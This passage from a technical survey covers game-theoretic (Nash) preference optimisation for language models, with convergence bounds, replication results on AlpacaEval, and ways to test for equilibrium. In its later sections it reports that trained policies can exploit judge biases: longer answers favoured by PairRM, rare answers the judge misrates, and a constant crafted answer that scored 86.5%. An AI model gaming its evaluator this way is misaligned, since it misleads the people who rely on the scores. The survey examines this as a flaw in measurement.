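where $S$ measures how often new policies can reveal disagreements that earlier pairs missed. The exponential factor has become $1/\tau^2$. Dividing by $T$ shows that the guaranteed gap falls as $1/\sqrt T$, either for the average of the policies or for the best of them.

Round $t$ adds $t$ new pairs, bringing the total to $t(t+1)$ responses, and the algorithm compares each of these with $t$ fresh opponents. Round $t$ therefore takes about $t^3$ comparisons, and $T$ rounds take about $T^4/4$. A hundred rounds take 26 million comparisons. Halving the guaranteed gap takes four times as many rounds and therefore 256 times as many comparisons.

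The constants are also very large. With $\tau = 0.1$, a million policies, $\delta = 0.01$, $S = 1$ and the smallest log-ratio limit that the theorem allows, the bound reaches an excess of 0.05 only after about $4\times10^{15}$ rounds. Nan and colleagues say they did not try to optimise the batch size. The theorem is important because it removes the exponential dependence on $1/\tau$, but does not give a practical sample size.

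A second version, BENPO, achieves a regret of order

$$\frac{d\,\log(T|\mathcal{P}|/\delta)}{\tau}$$

for an eluder coefficient $d$. With $d = 10$, a million candidate functions, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\tau = 0.1$, and ignoring the constant, the average duality gap falls to 0.1 after about 29,000 rounds. BENPO needs a solver that computes the exact equilibrium of a fitted game, and it must search all responses to each prompt for the most informative one. Its bound depends on the number of preference functions rather than the number of policies. Nan and colleagues leave open whether logarithmic regret is possible without a minimax solver.

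Exploration is easier when preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. For that case, Tengyang Xie and colleagues published exploratory preference optimisation (XPO) in 2025. It adds a term to the DPO loss that lowers the probability of responses the reference policy already gives, which pushes the policy towards less familiar ones. ENPO's extra term has the opposite sign because its explorer searches while the main policy must stay stable.

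A fixed score also makes old data more useful. Under Bradley–Terry, the optimal policy does not depend on the opponent, so as the trained policy improves, each batch covers the optimal policy's responses better than the last. Earlier verdicts also remain informative about the same scores. In a cyclic game, a policy may move away from responses that a future opponent will use. Rewards in such a game also depend on the current policy, so ENPO must re-estimate old responses' win rates every round, which is the main reason it needs very large batches.

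The next table summarises the guarantees, omitting constants and smaller logarithmic factors. In the row for greedy sampling, $d$ is the number of features.

| Method | Data | Main requirements | Guarantee | Dependence on class size | Dependence on $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative $\chi^2$ method | Fixed | Unilateral coverage | Gap of order $1/\sqrt n$ | $\log\lvert\Pi\rvert$ and $\log\lvert\mathcal{P}\rvert$ | None (original game) |
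| Pessimistic equilibrium | Fixed | Coverage of the Nash policy against any opponent; exact solver | Gap of order $1/\sqrt n$ | $\sqrt{\log\lvert\mathcal{P}\rvert}$ | None in the bound |
| Fitted equilibrium with reference penalty | Fixed | Unilateral coverage | Gap of order $1/n$ | $\log\lvert\mathcal{P}\rvert$ | $1/\tau^3$ |
| Main policy with enhancer | New each round | Exact solver; search for the most uncertain opponent | Excess $\epsilon$ from about $d^2/\epsilon^2$ comparisons | $\log\lvert\mathcal{P}\rvert$ | None in the bound |
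| Greedy sampling | New each round | Known features; exact solver | Regret of order $(\log T)^2$ | $d^4$ instead of a class size | $1/\tau$, with a further exponential factor under a KL penalty |
| INPO | New each round | None beyond its own samples | Can fail until a rare response appears | Not applicable | At least $e^{1/(4\tau)}$ pairs in the worst case |
| ENPO | New each round | Update targets in $\Pi$; search for an explorer | Regret of order $\sqrt T$ | $\log\lvert\Pi\rvert$ | $1/\tau^2$ |
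| BENPO | New each round | Exact solver; search over all responses | Regret of order $\log T$ | $\log\lvert\mathcal{P}\rvert$ | $1/\tau$ |

### Noise in the latest policy

Random errors in the judgements make it harder for the latest policy to converge, even when every response appears in the data. Suppose INPO's update estimates each response's reward from $k$ comparisons. The error in a reward has a variance of at most $1/(4k)$, and the update divides it by $\eta$ before adding it to the log-probability. Each round also shrinks old errors by a factor of $1-\tau/\eta$. When $\eta$ is large, the errors in the log-probabilities therefore build up to a variance of roughly

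$$\frac{1}{8\,k\,\eta\,\tau}$$

With $k = 5$, $\eta = 5$ and $\tau = 0.1$, this is a standard deviation of about 0.22. The policy keeps fluctuating by that amount no matter how long training lasts, whereas the exact update would converge.

Larger batches or smaller steps reduce the fluctuation, but both use more comparisons. The policy takes a multiple of $\eta/\tau$ rounds to lose the influence of its starting point. So to bring the standard deviation down to $s$, each response needs a multiple of $1/(8\tau^2s^2)$ comparisons in total, however they are divided among rounds. For $s = 0.05$, that is a multiple of 5,000 at $\tau = 0.1$ and of 500,000 at $\tau = 0.01$.

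For the latest policy to have a small gap $\epsilon$ in the original game, both $\tau$ and $s$ must shrink with $\epsilon$. The number of comparisons needed therefore grows as $1/\epsilon^4$, so halving the gap takes sixteen times as many. For the average policy, the number grows only as $1/\epsilon^2$ because the errors of different rounds tend to cancel, so halving the gap takes four times as many.

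This rough calculation applies to an update that discards each round's comparisons after using them. In a small game, an algorithm can avoid the extra comparisons by keeping all the results, refitting the preference function and solving the fitted game again. For a language model, this means using the methods above, with their requirements on coverage and on the class of preference functions.

### Solving a small game for each prompt

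Another option is to leave the policy unchanged and solve a game when the user asks a question. The model writes $K$ responses, the judge estimates the win probability for every pair, and a standard solver finds the equilibrium of the resulting $K \times K$ game. The system then draws its answer from that equilibrium. No training takes place, so neither $|\Pi|$ nor the update error matters.

The guarantee follows from a simple symmetry argument. Draw one extra response and consider the game with all $K+1$, assuming no exact ties, so that each game has one equilibrium. If the extra response has probability zero in the larger game's equilibrium, removing it changes nothing, and it does not beat the smaller game's equilibrium more than half the time. It can do so only if it belongs to the group of responses that the larger equilibrium uses. All $K+1$ responses came from the same policy, so each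 is equally likely to be the extra one. If the equilibrium uses $u$ responses on average, the probability that a fresh response beats the chosen mixture more than half the time is at most

$$\frac{u}{K+1}$$

When one response beats all the others, $u = 1$, and with eight responses, a ninth has at most an 11% chance of being better. For a cycle of three, that chance is at most 33%.

The argument also covers opponents that differ from the model. If an opponent gives no response more than $C$ times the model's probability, its win rate is at most

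$$\frac12 + \frac{C\,u}{2(K+1)}$$

An opponent restricted to the best tenth of the model's responses has $C = 10$. When $u = 1$, limiting its win rate to 55% takes 99 responses per prompt, and comparing every pair takes 4,851 judgements. A knockout tournament would need only 98 judgements if one response beats all the others and the judge's verdicts reliably reflect the majority. If the opponent is restricted to the best hundredth, the same limit takes 999 responses per prompt.

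Solving the game at inference time requires new comparisons for every question, whereas training makes its comparisons once. It also doesn't help find responses that the model almost never writes. In the counterexample of Nan and colleagues at $\tau = 0.01$, a sample of 999 responses would almost certainly contain only $b$.

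## Do training runs behave as the theory says?

Most published runs are scored on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 prompts. For each prompt, a language model judges the tested model's answer against a stored answer from a fixed opponent, and the score is the tested model's win rate. Because such judges favour long answers, the benchmark also gives a length-controlled win rate, which uses a regression to estimate what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. Scores below are length-controlled unless described as raw.

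### The first results, from 2024

SPPO, DNO and INPO all raised this score within three rounds. GPT-4 Turbo was both the opponent and the benchmark's judge in every row of the table.

| Method | Starting model | Judge during training | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | PairRM | 17.1% | 24.8% | 26.9% | 28.5% |
| SPPO | Llama 3 8B Instruct | PairRM | 22.9% | 31.7% | 35.2% | 38.8% |
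| DNO, 60,000 prompts | Orca-2.5 (7B) | GPT-4 Turbo | 10.8% | – | – | 22.6% |
| DNO, 600,000 prompts | Orca-2.5 (7B) | GPT-4 Turbo | 10.8% | 9.0% | 14.6% | 21.8% |
| INPO | Fine-tuned Llama 3 8B | 8B preference model | 16.0% | – | – | 42.6% |

The larger DNO run fell below its starting point in the first round, then continued for six rounds and reached 33.1%. SPPO made its largest gain in the first round. INPO gained an average of 8.9 points a round, and the smaller DNO run gained 3.9. The rows can't be compared fairly because the starting models and training judges differ. The INPO experiments included a comparison using the same starting model and preference model, in which repeated DPO reached 28.5% and SPPO reached 32.8%.

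### An independent replication of DNO

Tsai and colleagues rebuilt practical DNO and ran three rounds on two other models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1. They split about 64,000 prompts into three parts, one per round. GPT-4o wrote the teacher's answers, rated all the candidates and judged the benchmark. The benchmark opponents were GPT-4o itself and the older GPT-4-0613.

| Policy | Score against GPT-4o | Raw score against GPT-4o | Score against GPT-4-0613 | Average length (characters) |
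|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, start | 31.7% | 35.5% | 49.6% | 2,237 |
| Llama, round 1 | 39.0% | 43.0% | 61.4% | 3,281 |
| Llama, round 2 | 41.6% | 44.7% | 64.9% | 3,626 |
| Llama, round 3 | 45.3% | 48.3% | 70.2% | 3,786 |
| Mistral, start | 6.8% | 5.5% | 18.4% | 1,375 |
| Mistral, round 1 | 9.9% | 10.6% | 33.6% | 2,424 |
| Mistral, round 2 | 13.6% | 13.5% | 38.7% | 5,365 |
| Mistral, round 3 | 18.4% | 18.5% | 38.2% | 7,506 |

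Against GPT-4o, both models improved in every round, and Mistral's gains grew from 3.2 to 4.8 points. These scores don't suggest that training had finished after three rounds. Against GPT-4-0613, however, Mistral stopped improving after the second round, so whether the third round helped Mistral depends on the opponent.

Llama's answers became 69% longer and Mistral's more than five times as long, even though the rating instructions awarded points for concise answers. About 5% of Llama's final answers reached or nearly reached the limit of 4,096 tokens. The length-controlled score is meant to remove the advantage of long answers, but Tsai and colleagues did not check that its regression works for answers this long.

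Other methods trained on the same prompts gave smaller gains. Three passes of offline DPO brought Llama to 37.0% against GPT-4o, and supervised fine-tuning on highly rated answers brought it to 33.7%, both below its score after one round of DNO. This is consistent with the theory, under which training should use fresh responses from the current policy, but DNO also had new ratings and teacher answers from GPT-4o, which the other two methods lacked. Adding a stage of supervised fine-tuning before DNO made little difference to Llama's final score, but Mistral reached only 12.6% with it.

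After training, the 8B Llama scored higher than the 70B model of the same family, which scored 41.4%. The two models' answers were never compared with each other, and only the 8B model had been trained on answers and ratings from GPT-4o, which was also the judge.

Replacing GPT-4o as the rater with a larger open-weight model kept 62% of Llama's gain and 82% of Mistral's. The benchmark's judge stayed the same, so these runs do not show whether the gains shrank because the ratings were less accurate or because they resembled GPT-4o's less. With the open-weight rater, Mistral's score also stopped rising after one round, going from 16.4% to 14.3% and then to 16.3%.

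### Which parts of the procedure mattered?

Tsai and colleagues removed or changed parts of the method in a separate set of Llama runs, again with three rounds each. The scores are against GPT-4o.

| Variant | Score | Raw score | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 43.9% | 41.8% | 5,324 |
| No teacher's answers | 37.0% | 40.9% | 2,648 |
| Teacher's answer always labelled the winner | 35.2% | 42.0% | 3,207 |
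| Only pairs in which the teacher's answer wins | 38.0% | 38.6% | 4,802 |
| No reuse of earlier pairs | 35.0% | 41.6% | 2,489 |

Without the teacher's answers, the model learned only from comparisons among its own responses, which is strict self-play. It gained 5.3 points over the starting model, compared with 12.2 for the full procedure. By this measure, more than half of the full procedure's gain depended on imitating or competing with a stronger model, which the convergence theory does not require.

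In the raw scores, three of the four variants won about as many comparisons as the full procedure, so its advantage comes almost entirely from the length adjustment. That adjustment raised the score of the run with the longest answers and lowered the scores of the variants with shorter ones, which is odd for a correction meant to offset length. The regression behind it works prompt by prompt, so averages cannot explain the pattern, but the pattern is still a reason not to rely heavily on these differences.

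The case for reusing earlier pairs is somewhat stronger. The variant that dropped them started from a model with extra supervised fine-tuning, and a matching run that reused them scored 44.9% (45.1% raw). Dropping the old pairs lowered the score by 9.9 points (3.5 raw). Reuse violates the independence assumption in the single-round theorem, yet it seems to have helped here. It may keep the model from returning to faults that earlier rounds had penalised, although Tsai and colleagues did not check the answers for this.

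Two settings that matter in the theory had little visible effect:

- **Number of samples.** With one, three, five or seven responses per prompt, the score stayed between 43.9% and 46.0%. The number of selected pairs rose from 6,733 to 68,819, which should cut the theoretical limit on the update error by a factor of about three. More pairs also meant more training steps, so these runs do not isolate the effect of data.
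- **Rating margin.** The winner's minimum lead over the loser varied from one point to five, and the score stayed between 36.6% and 39.0%. The margin is supposed to justify treating each label as certain. A margin of one left 148,764 pairs and a margin of five only 1,815.

All the margin runs in the table scored lower than the full procedure. The run with the same two-point margin as the full procedure reached 37.7%, which is 6.2 points lower, although the two are nominally the same method. That run used different scripts and a limit on training steps. The gap is as large as some of the effects in the table. The optimiser's learning rate, which does not appear in the theory, changed raw scores against GPT-4-0613 by 5 to 10 points.

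Tsai and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so nobody knows how much the scores would vary between runs. They ran the experiments in the second half of 2024, and their judge, GPT-4o, is no longer a leading one. They had no human raters and did not test whether the method handles cyclic preferences, which is the main reason for using it. Their own SPPO and online DPO runs scored below the starting model after very little tuning, so they draw no conclusion about those methods.

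### What happens with a larger step?

Nan and colleagues varied the previous-policy penalty $\eta$ and trained each configuration three times. They compared INPO with direct ENPO (DENPO), a practical version of their exploratory method. Both started from Llama 3 8B Instruct and trained for three rounds of 20,000 prompts each. The table gives AlpacaEval scores with GPT-4o mini as the judge, followed by the standard deviation across runs. The starting model scored 34.8%.

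| $\eta$ | $\tau$ | INPO | DENPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0075 | 0.0025 | 53.7% ± 0.4 | 52.0% ± 1.3 |
| 0.00375 | 0.0025 | 52.1% ± 2.6 | 52.6% ± 3.1 |
| 0.001875 | 0.00125 | 46.3% ± 2.9 | 57.6% ± 2.9 |
| 0.0009375 | 0.000625 | 30.2% ± 2.4 | 58.3% ± 1.0 |

With the smallest $\eta$, which allows steps eight times larger, INPO finished below the model it started from in all three runs. Other tests gave the same result. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts, INPO scored 50.8% with the largest $\eta$ and 17.7% with the smallest, while the starting model scored 36.4%. DENPO, however, improved as $\eta$ fell.

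INPO's loss may explain this. In the first round, the loss has a target of raising the log-odds of each winner against its loser by $1/(2\eta)$, which is 67 at the largest $\eta$ and 533 at the smallest. Even the smaller target would multiply the odds by about $10^{29}$. Training cannot reach either target, but the loss may keep pushing the policy towards a larger target after a smaller one would have begun to slow it down. Nan and colleagues report scores but not the distance between successive policies, so the experiment does not show how far the policy moved in each run.

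The failure more likely comes from errors in learning the update, or from answers that the reward model overrates, than from cyclic preferences. The training judge was a reward model that gives each answer a single score, so its preferences could not form a cycle.

The experiment also does not fully separate the effect of $\eta$ from that of the reference penalty $\tau$, which was four times smaller in the last row than in the first. Only the first two rows have the same $\tau$, and INPO's scores there differ by less than the larger standard deviation. INPO did best at the largest $\eta$ tested, but at $\tau = 0.0025$ the proof that the latest policy converges requires $\eta$ to be at least 100, about 13,000 times that value.

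Unlike INPO, DENPO has ENPO's stabilising term and a version of its explorer, and it estimates win rates with four fresh opponents, so the comparison does not show which of these changes prevents the collapse. DENPO's explorer is also much weaker than the one in ENPO's theorem. Training pushes it towards whichever responses the last update made more probable, so it goes further in the same direction instead of searching for responses that the model almost never produces.

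A DENPO round took 15.9 GPU-hours, compared with 7.2 for INPO. To account for the difference, Nan and colleagues continued one INPO run to six rounds. Its score fell to 45.6%, from 54.0% at its best earlier checkpoint, and its Arena-Hard score fell to 33.8%, below that of the starting model. In this single run, more rounds did not bring steady progress.

### Where practice departs from the proofs

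| | Convergence proofs | Published training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 460 for ten candidate answers at $\eta = 5$ | Usually three, sometimes five or six |
| Previous-policy penalty $\eta$ | Large, and larger for longer runs | About 0.001 to 0.01 where known |
| Policy returned | Average of all rounds, or the latest under a strong enough penalty | Last checkpoint, or the best on validation data |
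| Reward | Exact win rate against the current policy | A few comparisons, rubric ratings or reward-model scores |
| Judge | The preference function that defines the goal | A model with biases of its own |

The replication took 35 to 45 hours for three rounds on four GPUs. At that rate, 460 rounds would take between seven and nine and a half months and need nearly ten million rating queries. Smaller rounds would take less time and fewer queries, but each would approximate its update target less accurately.

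With only three rounds, the parts of the algorithm that ensure convergence may hardly matter. For example, INPO's reference penalty is, in theory, what makes the latest policy settle, but the 2024 runs without it still reached 41.6%, one point less than with it.

A benchmark with one fixed opponent also cannot show the average policy's theoretical advantage, which is protection against the worst opponent. On such a benchmark, the average policy's raw score is the mean of its members' scores, so the best member always scores at least as high. For the Llama starting model and the three checkpoints that Tsai and colleagues trained from it, the mean is 42.9%, whereas the last checkpoint scores 48.3%.

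In the replication, the model generated its training responses at temperature 0.7 and its benchmark answers at 0.001. Temperature controls how randomly each token is chosen, and near zero the model gives almost the same answer every time. The benchmark therefore tested a nearly deterministic version of each policy, which cannot be a Nash policy on prompts where the equilibrium spreads probability over several answers.

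Rubric ratings can also conflict with direct comparisons by the same judge. After two rounds, Llama's answers to the training prompts had an average rating 0.26 points above GPT-4o's. Yet on AlpacaEval, GPT-4o preferred Llama's answers to its own in only 44.7% of comparisons. These results don't strictly contradict each other, because the prompts differed. The rating of GPT-4o's answers also fell from 4.86 in the first round to 4.26 in the third, although Tsai and colleagues had generated them all in advance. The later prompts may have been harder, or GPT-4o may have rated its own answers lower because Llama's answers next to them had improved.

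Exact estimates of the win rate may matter less than expected, at least at first. SPPO runs on Mistral finished at 28.3% with each reward estimated from two responses, and at 28.5% with five.

### Convergence to the wrong judge

All the convergence theorems concern the judge used in training. If the judge's probabilities differ from people's true preferences by at most $e$ for every pair of answers, a policy's duality gap is at most $2e$ larger under the true preferences than under the judge. An exact Nash policy for a judge that is off by up to 0.1 could therefore lose 60% of comparisons to some other policy when people decide the winner, however long training lasts.

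An error that is small only on average gives much weaker protection. Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, study the approach of solving a small game for each prompt. Let $\varepsilon$ be the judge's root-mean-square error on pairs of answers from the original model. With enough samples, the duality gap under the true preferences is at most

$$3\,\varepsilon\,C$$

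where $C$ is one divided by the probability of the model's rarest answer. With four equally likely answers and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the bound is 0.6. Hosseini and colleagues also construct cases in which the gap really is of order $\varepsilon C$, so no better algorithm could remove the problem in general. A rare answer contributes little to the average error, so the judge may be badly wrong about it, and a policy trained to win will tend to find such answers.

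One comparison method in the 2024 SPPO experiments was repeated training with the IPO loss, starting from the same Mistral model as SPPO and using the same judge, PairRM. PairRM ranked each new IPO version above the one before it, but the score from GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval fell from 23.8% after the first round to 21.1% and then 20.1%, while the average answer grew from 1,693 to 2,760 characters. PairRM even ranked the final IPO version above the final SPPO version, which GPT-4 Turbo scored at 28.5%. PairRM may favour longer answers, in which case the IPO model kept improving in the training game by increasingly exploiting that bias.

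### Why a rising score is not evidence of equilibrium

The benchmark's judge has biases too. Tsai and colleagues cite a 2026 study of preference leakage, the tendency of a judge to favour models trained on data from itself or a related model. The average leakage score was about 24% when the judge had generated the training data, and 3% to 9% when the judge and generator only belonged to the same family. In the replication, GPT-4o was the judge and had also generated training data. Its answers won in 23% to 67% of the pairs selected in each round, so part of the measured gain may be a growing resemblance to GPT-4o. The 24% figure comes from other experiments and cannot simply be subtracted from that gain.

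Whether a model appears to improve can also depend on the test. In the larger DNO run, the AlpacaEval score roughly tripled. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades two-turn conversations from 1 to 10, the model's score rose from 6.88 to a peak of 7.42 after two rounds, then fell to 6.97 after six. MT-Bench is noisy because it has only 80 questions, but its scores do not show the same steady rise.

Tsai and colleagues also cite a model that ignored the prompt, gave the same specially crafted answer every time, and scored 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0. A model can therefore get a very high score without giving any useful answers, though this does not mean that self-play models exploit the benchmark in the same way.

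In the preference game, that constant answer is a strong reply to the benchmark's reference model. If its raw win rate was also close to 86.5%, the reference model has a duality gap of at least 0.73 under this judge. A Nash policy for the same judge could not lose to the constant answer. Exact convergence might therefore produce a policy that writes similar nonsense.

Even with a perfect judge, a score against one opponent would not be enough, because a policy can improve against that opponent while getting worse against another, as happened in the worked example.

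### How could one test for equilibrium?

The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) describes a small duality gap as a formal certificate of approximate alignment. The certificate is only as reliable as the judge, and obtaining it would require finding the best possible opponent. Testing a policy against any particular opponent gives a lower bound on the gap. Such tests can show that a policy is far from equilibrium, but a policy that passes them may still lose to an untested opponent.

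Existing scores provide some of these lower limits on the gap. GPT-4o beat the final Mistral policy in about 81% of comparisons in the replication, so that policy's gap under GPT-4o's judgement was at least 0.63 on those prompts. For the final Llama policy, the lower limit is only 0.03. A small model's gap could be smaller against opponents from its own policy class, because it may be unable to write answers like GPT-4o's.

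The training data allow another rough check. At equilibrium, every answer that the policy gives to a prompt has a reward of 1/2, so large differences in quality among its own answers should be rare. Tsai and colleagues kept a pair of the model's own answers only if their ratings differed clearly. This left about 21,500 pairs from Llama in the first round and 7,700 in the third, compared with 19,100 and 18,400 from Mistral. Llama's answers apparently became more even in quality, while Mistral's did not. Evenness alone is weak evidence of equilibrium, because a policy that always gives the same losing answer also has no variation.

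Another test is to compare a policy with the best of its own answers. If a policy were at equilibrium under PairRM, choosing the answer that PairRM ranks highest from several samples would not produce an opponent that beats it. In the SPPO experiments, choosing from 16 samples this way added 5.3 points on AlpacaEval for the Mistral model before SPPO training and 3.6 points after three rounds. The evidence is indirect because AlpacaEval's judge was GPT-4 Turbo, not PairRM, but it suggests that the final policy could still have improved under PairRM.

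Training a dedicated opponent is a more demanding test. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) froze checkpoints of Solly, a self-play agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, and used reinforcement learning to train separate opponents to exploit them. The opponents earned about 1.0 a round against a checkpoint with only 10,000 steps of training, and less against later ones. This decline is much closer to the theory's measure of progress than a rising score against a fixed rival.

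For a language model, one would freeze the policy and train a second model to beat it, with the second model's win rate as the reward. The two should then compete on new prompts, with a second judge used to check whether the opponent wins by exploiting the first judge. Repeating the test on every checkpoint would show whether the policies are becoming harder to beat. Each test could take as much compute as a round of training or more, and a weak opponent could make the policy look better than it is.

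An indirect estimate from the distance to equilibrium is less promising. Zhou and colleagues prove that the duality gap of the penalised game is at most

$$\frac{2|Y|^2}{\tau}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\,\|\,\pi) + 2\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*_\tau)$$

For three answers and $\tau = 0.1$, the first coefficient is 180. For text, $|Y|^2$ is enormous, and the distance from the equilibrium policy $\pi^*_\tau$ can't be measured because nobody knows that policy.

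Nan and colleagues define the duality gap and prove bounds on it, but they report only benchmark scores for their experiments with language models. The replication of DNO also reports only benchmark scores, and it did not test the average policy to which the guarantee applies. The head-to-head comparisons among SPPO, DPO and IPO checkpoints come closer to measuring the gap because they include several opponents, but none of those opponents was trained specifically to beat the policy being tested.
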